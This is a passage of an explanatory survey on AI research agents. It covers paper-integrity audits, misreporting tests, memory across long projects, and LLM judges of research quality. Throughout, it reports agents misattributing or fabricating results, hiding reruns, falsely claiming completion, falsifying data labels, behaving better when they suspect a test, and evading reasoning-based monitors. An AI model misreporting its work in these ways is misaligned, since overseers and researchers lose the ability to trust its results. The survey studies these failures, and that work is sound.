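*Into the Unknown* (2026) offers a larger test with newer models. Nine agents each wrote a follow-up to each of 15 recent papers, in fields such as quantum computing, materials science and scientific machine learning. GPT-6 Astra then audited the 135 submissions for integrity, with access to each agent's files. It checked, for example, whether the reported numbers came from recorded results and whether the code matched the described method. A paper failed if it didn't meet every criterion, and only 21 passed. The table combines these results with a later analysis by Alfaqeeh and colleagues.

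| Agent | Papers that passed the audit, out of 15 | Failed checks of code against paper | Numbers that a program traced to the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 16% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 28% | 14% |
| Each of six others | 0 | 56–84% | 8–17% |

The other six, which include Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, still passed no papers when *Into the Unknown* lowered the passing threshold to 90% of the criteria. Astra's total rose to 13 papers, and Sol's and Opus 5.5's rose to 9 each.

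The judge was the same model as the top-scoring agent, which is a reason to doubt its grades. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, it also ranked OpenAI's agents first, but it passed 12 papers, while the original judge had passed 6. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the pass rates.

In most failures, the paper did not match the work the agent had done. One agent reported 400 rounds of training when its logs showed 320. Checks that compared the code with the paper failed 52% of the time, and checks that traced numbers to their sources failed 38% of the time. Only 1% of checks for hard-coded results failed. The rate for selective reporting was 5%, which may be an underestimate because a judge can miss an undisclosed rerun more easily than a wrong number of training rounds.

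Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled a sample of individual numbers by hand. Of 211 reported results, 53 lacked support from the right source. The sample over-represented numbers that their program had already traced, and after correcting for this, roughly a quarter to a third of all numbers lacked support. In 47 of the 53 cases, the value appeared elsewhere in the agent's files, attached to a different run, measure or model. The other 6 values appeared nowhere in the files. They conclude that unsupported numbers are usually real but misattributed, and less often fabricated.

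The split of 47 to 6 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. As a control, the researchers slightly changed numbers from the papers so that they were certainly wrong, and 88% of the changed numbers still matched something in the files. Agents save so many numbers that an invented one would usually match one of them by chance. For instance, one reported "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

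Some individual cases are more convincing. One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its own method, but its files show that exact score for the baseline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Agents certainly misattribute results, but the true share of fabricated numbers could be well above 6 in 53.

### What the developers' own tests show

AI companies test for misreporting mainly in coding, and their newer models do much better. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts misleading statements in a model's final message, such as a false claim that it finished or checked something. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, models needed a search tool that was broken, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. On updated versions of the two tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's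 failure rates were nearly eight and nearly sixteen times those of GPT-6 Sol, a later model.

OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so these ratios don't show how often users will encounter it. A simulation based on 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company gives a better estimate. A monitoring model flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI gives overclaiming success as a typical example, but the figures also include other misbehaviour, so overclaiming alone must be less common.

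The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. Part of the improvement may therefore come from misbehaviour the monitor now misses. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* goes further and treats some of the model's better behaviour as a warning sign. This objection applies less to the coding test because that test is based on what the model tells the user.

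Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 that the model summarised its coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 also fished for a better score in InnovationEval, and none of its 15 papers passed the audit in *Into the Unknown*, so honest code summaries evidently don't guarantee an accurate research paper.

Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic's investigators use tools that examine a model's internal state as well as its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found Claude Mythos 5.2 treating the situation as a test, and letting this affect a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.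 If suspecting a test makes models more honest, the companies' tests understate how often misreporting happens in ordinary use.

### Whether the agent knows

An agent might overclaim because it doesn't realise that its result is weak, or it might realise this and report the result anyway.

The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues support the explanation that these are unintentional mistakes, since the agents showed no significant reward hacking and seem to have reported honestly what they knew. Some of the misattributed numbers also look like mistakes, such as a standard deviation from a different experiment that one agent gave as its method's error. Counting how many of the wrong numbers make the agent's own method look better would help test this, since unintentional mistakes should sometimes make it look worse.

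Other evidence suggests that some agents knowingly claim more than their results show. In the InnovationEval transcripts, both agents recognised that their reruns would falsely inflate their scores. In MLR-Bench, the coding agent almost certainly knew that its experiment had failed, because it wrote the program that made up the data. In most of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work but kept its conclusion.

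Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, where the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. This suggests that Astra had chosen to falsify the labels rather than made random errors, although the explanation may just have made it more careful. In answer to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims to a human. Apollo warns that the low rates are weak evidence of good behaviour, because at the highest reasoning effort Astra stated in about half of the samples that it was being tested.

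The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in Claude Code in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. This result is consistent with agents either not recognising failure or hiding it.

Transcripts can't fully settle whether such behaviour is deliberate. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning that never appears in the text. Owen and Bye had the remark about fishing for better checkpoints, but still could not tell how far the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Information can also get lost between stages. In MLR-Bench, a coding agent ran the experiments and a separate model wrote the paper, so the second model may not have detected that the data were fake.

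Neither explanation covers every case. An agent that invents data or doesn't disclose reruns probably knew at some point that its result was worthless. Reporting numbers from the wrong run is more likely to be a mistake.

### How much people have to check

If agents mostly make honest mistakes, the errors should be scattered through a paper, so a spot check will reveal an unreliable paper. The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could process contained an average of 147 numbers each, excluding whole numbers and numbers with one significant digit. If 30% of a paper's numbers lack support, a random sample of ten will include at least one unsupported number 97% of the time.

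An agent that has identified its result as weak is more likely to inflate its most important number. A random sample of ten numbers would include that one only 7% of the time. Tracing it to its source wouldn't reveal the inflation if the agent reported the best of ten reruns, because that score does come from a real run. To detect this, a reviewer would need a complete list of the runs or would have to repeat the main experiment with new seeds.

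Software can do some of the tracing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that looks for each of a paper's numbers in the agent's result files and compares the words around it in the paper with the labels in the file. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 matches it certified. But it certifies only about 23% of numbers, or 34 in an average paper, and most of the rest are also correct, so its failure to certify a number is only weak evidence that the number is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, accepted nearly all of the supported numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. In the main comparison, the program and the model both accepted 52 numbers and were right about 51 of them.

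Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using one. Their conclusion is fair for agents that choose which runs to report. A scaffold could do part of the checking by recording every run in a log that the agent can't edit and by repeating the main experiment. Repeating it ten times would use more compute but take people very little time.

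## Memory and lost context in long projects

An agent that works for days soon loses track of its early work, so a log of every run would help the agent as well as the person checking it. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows a competition task in which the code, plans and program output grew to more than 200,000 tokens. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi and colleagues) lists context length as a hard limit on its agents. Their scores levelled off after about nine hours, though their narrow search could also explain that.

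### Forgetting, drifting and failing to learn

An agent forgets a fact that has left its context window unless it looks the fact up. In the projects described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, the coding agent made up hyperparameters instead of reading them in the plan. It also called functions from earlier in the project with the wrong arguments. The agent that outlined the paper relied on recent files and skipped the original idea and hypotheses, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation.

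Instruction drift can happen even when the rule is still in the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues blame context rot during compaction for the rules that agents ignored in the shadow evaluations. But when Trehan and Chopra gave Claude Code the current instructions for making local files available on a cloud service, it kept using an outdated command, presumably because it had learned that command in training. New messages can also displace old rules. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, earlier models sometimes treated a mid-task correction as a new goal and lost track of the original constraints. OpenAI says that Astra handles this better.

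An agent can also remember every fact and follow every rule but still fail to draw general lessons from its trials. For example, it might correctly record that five training runs with large batches crashed, then start a sixth with an even larger batch.

Questioning the agent would help to tell these failures apart. If it can't state the learning rate of an earlier run, it has forgotten it. If it quotes the page limit and then exceeds it, it has drifted from the instruction, and a better archive won't help. The agent with the five crashes also has a good archive, but it hasn't worked out what the crashes have in common.

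### One record through two compactions

Suppose an agent tests a new learning-rate schedule, B, in run 14. The plan called for a learning rate of 0.0003, but a typo set it to 0.003. The run used half the data and became unstable at step 900. The agent writes all this down and moves on.

Some hours later the context window fills, and the model summarises the run as "Run 14: schedule B at learning rate 0.003, unstable from step 900, see log 14". By the next day the window has filled again, and the new summary contains only "Schedule B is unstable; schedule C is best so far".

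| Detail | After one compaction | After two | Later decision that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule B failed | Kept | Kept | Whether to try something else |
| The learning rate was 0.003 | Kept | Lost | Whether B caused the failure |
| The plan called for 0.0003 | Lost | Lost | Whether to rerun B |
| The run used half of the data | Lost | Lost | Whether B and C are comparable |
| The location of the log | Kept | Lost | Where to check the rest |

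The agent now has time for one more experiment. With the full record, it would rerun B at the right learning rate, but with only the second summary, it will probably keep adjusting C. It could still open the log, but it has no reason to because the question looks settled.

Repeated summaries compound the loss. If each compaction has an 80% chance of preserving a given detail, the detail has a 64% chance of surviving two compactions and an 11% chance of surviving ten. With a single note written from the full record, the detail's chance of surviving would stay at 80% however long the project lasted.

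### Logs, searchable history and restarts

Trehan and Chopra had Claude Code end each session with a log entry listing the work it had completed, the decisions it had made and why, and the files it had changed. They instructed it not to overwrite or summarise earlier entries, which prevents information loss from compounding across sessions. They also put the experiment's settings in a file that they mentioned in every task prompt. The logs helped, but they grew long, and the agents produced so many files that keeping track of them became another problem.

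Accumulated notes can mislead an agent. The note "Schedule C is best so far" becomes false as soon as schedule D beats it, and someone then has to correct the note. Models can also give a note too much weight. *When Memories Get Good* reports that Kimi K2.5 still treats notes at the start of its context window as important when they are irrelevant.

When a context window fills up in Codex, GPT-6 Astra can now carry its notes into the next one without repeatedly compressing them into a single summary. It can also search earlier windows for test results or requirements that never reached its notes. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature and planned to make it Astra's default within weeks. Search would recover a missing detail, such as the learning rate of a failed run, but only if the agent suspected that something was missing. It would be safer for the agent to always record a failed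 run's settings in its notes.

A restart file lets the scaffold discard the entire old context window. The file records the goal, the rules, what the agent has tried and what comes next, and the agent reads it at the start of a new session. Kirgis and colleagues improvised something similar in their shadow evaluations. After a session reset, the scaffold gave the agent a short summary of the error and pointed it back to its project files.

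A new helper agent also starts without the clutter of the old context window, but it has only the information the main agent gives it. If the main agent has lost the fact that run 14 used the wrong learning rate, the helper won't have it either.

Repeating instructions does not always prevent instruction drift. When Kirgis and colleagues reran one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they put nearly all the instructions in one file that the agent read on every turn, but its draft still had badly formatted figures and no appendices. A scaffold can enforce some rules more reliably with a program, such as by rejecting any paper over nine pages, but no simple program can check whether an agent has explored enough.

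### Layered memory

Zhu and colleagues' ML-Master 2.0 sorts its memory by how long each item is likely to stay useful. The agent draws up a plan with several directions, each containing several concrete suggestions, and works on them in parallel. During this work, the code and program output stay in the context window in full. When the plan is finished, a model summarizes what the work established, such as that a certain feature is harmful, and the scaffold removes the raw output. After the task, the model writes general advice and files it under a description of the task. A new task starts with the advice from the past tasks whose descriptions are most similar.

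This kept the window to about 70,000 tokens on the task that had filled more than 200,000. Zhu and colleagues then removed parts of the memory and ran each version once on 22 of MLE-Bench's data-science competitions. The full system won medals in 16 competitions, the version that kept all the raw output and wrote no summaries won medals in 13, and the version without the advice from other tasks won medals in 12.

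The gaps of three or four competitions are probably real, even though they come from single runs, because the full system's score on these competitions varied by only about one medal over three runs. A version without the raw output won only 5 medals, but it also could not revise its code after seeing an error, so that result is weak evidence about memory.

The advice came from 407 competitions outside MLE-Bench. This is good evidence that written lessons can carry over from one task to another, at least when the tasks are similar. An open research question may not resemble any task in the archive.

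### Separate records against a running summary

The most careful comparison of memory designs is *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested one agent while changing a single part of its memory at a time. The agent made 100 attempts at each of 10 data-science competitions and 50 attempts at each of 50 problems in speeding up GPU programs, and received a score after every attempt. Its context was limited to 32,000 tokens. In the baseline version, the scaffold permanently dropped the oldest attempts when the context filled up.

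Two of the changes were to the history of attempts. In folding, a model wrote a short digest of each attempt, and the agent saw all the digests and could open any attempt in full. In compaction, a model merged older attempts into one running summary and kept only the latest in full. The other changes were to a library of lessons that the agent wrote for itself. The scaffold deleted lessons that the agent hadn't selected for five attempts in a row, merged similar lessons, or promoted useful ones to rules that appeared in every prompt.

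| Change | Average gain over the baseline | Range over three models and two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Folding | 8.6% | 1.6% to 19.2% |
| Deleting unused lessons | 4.1% | 1.0% to 6.8% |
| Promoting lessons to rules | 3.0% | 1.0% to 6.0% |
| Merging similar lessons | 2.2% | 0.7% to 4.5% |
| Compaction | 0.3% | −1.7% to 1.9% |

Compaction is the usual remedy in coding agents, but the version Tam and colleagues tested, which repeatedly rewrites one summary, was barely better than discarding old attempts. Summaries did help in ML-Master 2.0, which writes a separate one for each phase and leaves it unchanged. Both results favour writing each record once and keeping it separate.

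The test's 32,000-token limit is far below what current models can hold, so agents run out of room sooner than they normally would. Folding also has a limit, because the digests themselves take up space. With a hundred digests in 32,000 tokens, each can be at most 320 tokens long, and with a thousand, at most 32.

The results for lessons are harder to interpret. The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, selected six or seven lessons per attempt, while the strongest, gpt-6-sol, selected about one every two attempts. Yet deleting unused lessons raised gpt-6-sol's result on the GPU problems by 4.6%. It is unclear how this could help so much when the model selected so few lessons, and some of the gain may be noise.

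### Practice at a board game

In these experiments a program scored each attempt and the agent could build on its best one. Epoch AI tested whether agents improve at something unfamiliar by having them repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game. The player builds a deck of cards, explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives. Agents had the rules, a card database and a folder for notes. They knew that only the last fifth of their games would count.

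In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games. Their scores stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives, partly because of poor tactics. Threats remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round this way and gets about 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than 8 rounds.

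The agents also explored very little. There are 32 broad types of deck, and the best may score twice as much as the worst, but each agent spent at least half of its practice games on one type. An agent's notes can't contain lessons from decks it never tried, so part of this apparent failure to learn was due to the same narrow search seen in research tasks.

When Epoch AI gave the agents a strategy guide written by an experienced player, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a later, more detailed guide helped more. The agents could make some use of good notes but didn't write good notes themselves. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI contracted to audit the test, found that the agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes.

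Newer models learn from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's better score from the last two of ten games with its better score from two games played without practice. Because both figures are the best of two, luck inflates them about equally. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October it was 5 objectives for Opus 5.5 in one setting and 2 to 3 for other leading models. Epoch AI now runs each model only five times, so the largest gain may be partly due to chance.

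A high score doesn't prove that a model has learned. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarises the follow-up reports. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it bypassed much of the game. Astra could have discovered the trick through play or worked it out from the card database, and we can't tell which from the score.

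### Whether the agent saw the evidence

*AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) tested what agents know after practice and where they learned it. The agents played Outer Wilds, a video game in which the player explores a small solar system for 22 minutes before the sun explodes and everything except the player's knowledge resets. After each of eight rounds, the agent answered 164 questions about the game's world and had to cite the recorded frames and position that supported each answer. Two language models judged the answers and the evidence.

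GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on the questions rose from 14.6% to 26.8%, but by the last round its cited evidence supported only 59% to 68% of its correct answers, depending on the judge. The unsupported answers could be guesses, facts about the game from its training data, or real observations that it could no longer locate.

Between the third and eighth rounds, the agent's memory grew from 618 records to 1,046, but the agent uncovered none of the new clues that the game records as rumours. Of the 21 answers that became correct after the third round, 12 cited only evidence from earlier rounds. The agent may have understood old evidence better on a second look, which would be a benefit of keeping records.

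The agent learned mostly isolated facts. It answered 14 of 36 questions about who or what something was, but none of the 10 about how to do something, such as getting past an electrical barrier. Yu and Tian note that clumsy control of the game can look like lack of knowledge, because an agent that can't reach a place can't learn about it. Similarly, a research agent with broken experiment code can't learn what a working experiment would have shown.

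### Better notes or changing weights

Continual learning means that a model keeps improving after its developers finish training it. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) uses the term for both memory features, which are already widely used, and changes to a model's weights after release, which are still a research topic. How far an agent can get with memory alone is disputed.

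*When Memories Get Good* predicts that AI memory will improve considerably during 2026 and 2027, because models are getting better at using notes and at finding details in long context windows. Models have continued to improve at finding details. On a test of identifying the right passage among eight similar ones in a text of 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

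A longer context window doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points lower at the board game when Epoch AI let it fill most of its window than when it compacted its context at 250,000 tokens. Fable 5 scored 11.9 points higher with the longer window, but Epoch AI found that only models in the Fable series benefited significantly.

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* argues that notes can't supply understanding. Suppose a model that has never encountered linear algebra has a textbook on it in its context window. The model must make sense of the book within the single calculation that produces each token. Writing on a scratchpad doesn't change the model's weights, so it understands the book no better at the second token than at the first.

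This argument is strongest for ideas unlike anything in the training data. A research agent's training already covers linear algebra, and the agent can record why schedule B failed in one sentence of familiar words. Written reasoning may also be more powerful than the argument implies, since a model can work out a small result, write it down and build on it. The argument is more persuasive for skills that people struggle to put into words, such as recognizing from a training curve that the code has a bug.

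Recent results show that models with fixed weights can pick up new rules quickly. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of short puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people did, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Models also improved at the board game without any change to their weights. But these results don't show that such learning continues for long. Extending practice from 10 games to 18 helped so little that Epoch AI stopped doing it, although most of those tests predate the models that learn best.

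When a network learns something new, the changes to its weights can overwrite what it knew before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* traces this effect back more than 35 years and describes it as still unavoidable in modern language models. An agent that retrained itself after every experiment might remember run 14 perfectly but become worse at writing code.

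## How well language models judge results and research quality

An agent can keep perfect records and still go wrong if it misjudges its results. It also has to judge which experiment to run next, whether anyone has already tried an idea, and whether a draft is ready to submit. In many scaffolds, an AI judge makes some of these decisions, and its mistakes can spoil a project that the agent otherwise ran well.

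### Four judgments

The table separates four judgments, using the example of an agent that tests a new learning-rate schedule.

| Judgment | Question in the example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a result is real | Did the schedule cause the gain of 0.4 points? | Reading the logs and repeating the runs |
| Whether an experiment will work | Would the schedule also help a larger model? | Running the experiment |
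| Whether an idea is new | Has anyone published this schedule, and is it a real advance? | A literature search for the first half, expert opinion for the second |
| Whether a finished paper is good | Does it belong at a leading conference? | Expert opinion |

When a question is a matter of opinion, a judge's score measures its agreement with experts. Experts often disagree with each other, so even a perfect judge would not score 100%.

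### Whether a result is real

Agents take less care than experts to account for random variation. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the strongest human researchers in *TasteVal* used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

Models are better at finding errors visible in the text of a paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors included altered numbers, broken equations and misdescribed citations. The choice of model mattered most. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. With detailed instructions,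 GPT-5.5 caught 81.1% of the errors in the machine learning papers. Running code raised Opus 4.7's detection of numerical errors in the astrophysics papers from 79.1% to 91.1%. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10% on the unaltered papers.

An invented experiment, unlike a planted error, need not contradict anything else in the paper or in a source it cites. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers from made-up data and had three other OpenAI models review them. They set the acceptance threshold so that the reviewers would accept about the same share of real submissions as ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The most successful trick was to claim enormous improvements, which got 67% of the papers accepted, or 82% with a slightly lower threshold. The reviewers often accepted papers they had flagged as suspicious. For example, o3 gave accepting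 scores to between a quarter and a half of the papers it had raised integrity concerns about, depending on the trick.

Asking the models only to detect fabrication didn't help much. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated ones but also 84% of the real ones, so it was right 57% of the time. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. But if a fabricated paper is consistent throughout, no reviewer can tell from the manuscript alone that the experiments never took place.

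### What reviewers see in the files

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* compared reviews with and without access to the agents' files. Its test, ResearchArena, gave three agents a research area and brief guidelines, and collected 39 papers from each. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool, scored the manuscripts on ICLR's 0-to-10 scale. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs, and looked up the references online. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files.

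| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that do not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that depart from the experimental plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

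When reviewers saw only the papers, Claude Code's matched the average human submission to ICLR, which scored 5.42. Once they could also see the files, almost every paper fell below the acceptance threshold. The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

They traced the weakness to fabricated results, underpowered experiments, and plans that the agent did not carry out. Fabricated results and abandoned plans show up only in the files. Underpowered experiments are usually visible in the paper itself, which reports one small dataset or one seed, but the automated reviewer was lenient towards honest, narrow papers.

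The two kinds of review used different reviewers and instructions, so the fall in scores can't be attributed to the files alone. Claude Code lost as many points as Kimi Code, although far fewer of its papers contradicted their files. Comparing topics gives better evidence of the files' effect. Kimi Code's papers on topics that need GPUs scored 0.2 points higher than its other papers when the reviewer saw only the manuscript, but 0.5 points lower when reviewers saw the files. The researchers attribute this to agents writing more polished papers in popular fields such as computer vision, where the experiments are also harder to run correctly.

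### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

An agent that could predict results could save its computing budget for experiments whose outcome is uncertain. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to solutions for eight data-science competitions, half intended to raise the score and half to lower it. Five models then predicted the new score from the code, its current score and the proposed change.

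Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. Its R², the share of the variation in the changes' actual effects that a linear fit to its predictions explains, was 0.49, compared with 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for Kimi K3. Under a simple statistical model, an agent that picks the top-ranked idea from a large set gets √R² of the gain from the best idea, or 70% for Opus 5.5. Accuracy depended heavily on the task, and Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on one competition to 0.02 on another. The models did not favour their own ideas, which is reassuring because an agent usually has to judge its own.

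Picking ideas in a real project is probably harder, because all the ideas are meant to help and an agent can't gain accuracy by spotting ones designed to lower the score.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because an actual change of 2 units (standard deviations of the outcomes) corresponded to a prediction of only about 1.2 from Opus 5.5. Such underestimation can be appropriate, because a forecaster with incomplete information should make predictions that vary less than the outcomes do. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the slope of predictions against outcomes equals R². Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, above its R² of 0.49. These figures imply that when it predicted a gain of 1 unit, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 (0.49/0.61), so an agent relying on its forecasts would see gains fall short of the prediction more often than exceed it.

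Models in *TasteVal* also saw earlier results from the same project before predicting the scores of 1,173 experiments on four tasks. Always predicting an unchanged score gave an average error of 0.608 on the benchmark's scale, and random variation between runs keeps the error from falling below about 0.211. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, models have closed half the gap between these two figures.

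Records of past experiments seem to help language models rank research ideas and predict outcomes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested 13 models on more than 2,600 experiment records and found that adding research knowledge could improve their ranking of ideas more than switching models or raising reasoning effort. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a model on past runs, and the trained model predicted outcomes better than two much larger models that relied on prompts alone. Neither larger model was among the strongest available, so the comparison doesn't show that the trained model would beat a leading one.

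### Whether an idea is new

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how much an AI judge's verdict on novelty depends on how the question is asked. They used reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, one pool held 154 ideas from highly rated accepted papers whose reviewers praised their originality, and another held 145 ideas from poorly rated rejected papers whose reviewers disputed their originality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 154 more ideas given only the name of a research area, so the researchers assumed these were less novel than the first pool. An expert who compared 30 pairs preferred the human idea every time.

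Six models judged the ideas singly or in pairs. One version of the pairwise prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another version didn't mention the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. On pairs of one human and one generated idea, leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Ties counted as wrong answers, so they may account for some of the drop. But the changed verdicts show that the model's judgments are unstable even if some of the labels are wrong, because conflicting verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

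The usual remedies did not reliably improve the judging. Giving the judge related papers raised some models' scores by up to 16 points but lowered others'. One judge rated an idea as novel, then classified it as a simple combination after receiving two papers that each covered half of the idea. Two programs built to check novelty scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt.

Opus 4.6 judged single ideas fairly well, with an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100 on the human ideas. This score may overstate its ability to judge novelty, because the two pools of human ideas also differed in general quality, so a judge could score well by recognising the better papers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than the six judges, scored 11 points below Opus 4.6 in a test with generated ideas, even with unlimited web searches.

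Current models do much better on the narrower question of whether anyone has already studied something. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 questions from papers just accepted at a conference on language models and limited the models' searches to earlier work. GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but said so plainly for only 8% when it could answer freely. In most of its free-form answers, it acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having answered most of it.

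A model that always answered "unstudied" would get all 40 questions right, so Zyskind also tested questions that earlier papers had answered. On a mixture of both kinds, six leading models were right 89% to 99% of the time. The models can evidently tell the two kinds apart, but their ordinary answers don't show it. Some hedging is fair because most new papers build on close predecessors, but the models also exaggerated the overlap with earlier work. Of 43 claims that a cited paper nearly answered the question, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked each paper separately. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately, but their ordinary answers differed more from their judgments. A scaffold that screens ideas should therefore prompt the model for a yes or no rather than rely on a general discussion.

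### Whether a finished paper is good

The scores that language models give papers carry some information about the papers' quality. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models gave significantly higher scores to 200 accepted ICLR papers than to 100 rejected ones. Two of the models typically gave accepted papers a 6 and rejected papers a 4, as human reviewers did.

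The Stanford reviewer did much worse in ResearchArena's check on 200 human-written papers. It gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. Human reviewers' averages were 6.54 and 5.02. That gap looks larger partly because the conference used those scores to make its decisions.

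An AI reviewer can also give a paper a sensible score but an unhelpful review. *PRISM* (2026) found that several AI reviewing systems wrote much the same critiques for accepted and rejected papers, while human critiques differed clearly between the two. Authors learn little from such reviews about how to get a rejected paper accepted.

### Criticising work and improving it

Language models often criticise research better than they improve it, which researchers call the generator-verifier gap. Kirgis and colleagues saw signs of it in the shadow evaluations, where AI reviews raised many of the experts' objections but the agents mostly responded with caveats. This is partly because criticism takes less work. A reviewer can object to hand-picked data in one sentence, but the agent then has to find better data, repeat the experiments and perhaps give up its main claim.

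The reviews also listed serious objections alongside many minor ones, which made it hard to see which mattered most. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, found a similar problem when comparing AI reviews of 48 papers with the official record. Most of the systems treated 25% to 55% of their objections to accepted papers as grounds for rejection. The senior reviewers who accepted those papers treated none of the official objections that way.

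*LLM-REVal* (2025) examined 22 papers that a model had written and then revised after AI reviews. Of the 174 problems that rewriting could fix, 81 improved. Another 56 needed more than rewriting, such as a new experiment.

The gap is easier to close when the correction is mechanical. Zyskind used a template to build answers about novelty from each model's own yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the cited papers. For GPT-6 Astra, this raised the share of questions that the answers plainly described as open from 8% to 95%. But the model already had all the information those answers needed, whereas an agent with a badly designed experiment has to come up with a better design.

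We can't tell from the shadow evaluations how good the critics were, because both papers were bad. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but a program that rejected every paper would have done just as well. To distinguish the reviewer from such a program, we would also need the reviewer's verdicts on good papers.

### When most of the papers are bad

Half of the 48 papers in Jin's sample had been accepted. One AI system that states its own decisions, running on Claude Opus, accepted only 8.3% of them. A reviewer that rejected every paper in the sample would still be right half the time. Another system seemed to accept even fewer, but Jin had to infer its decisions from the text and counted unclear ones as rejections.

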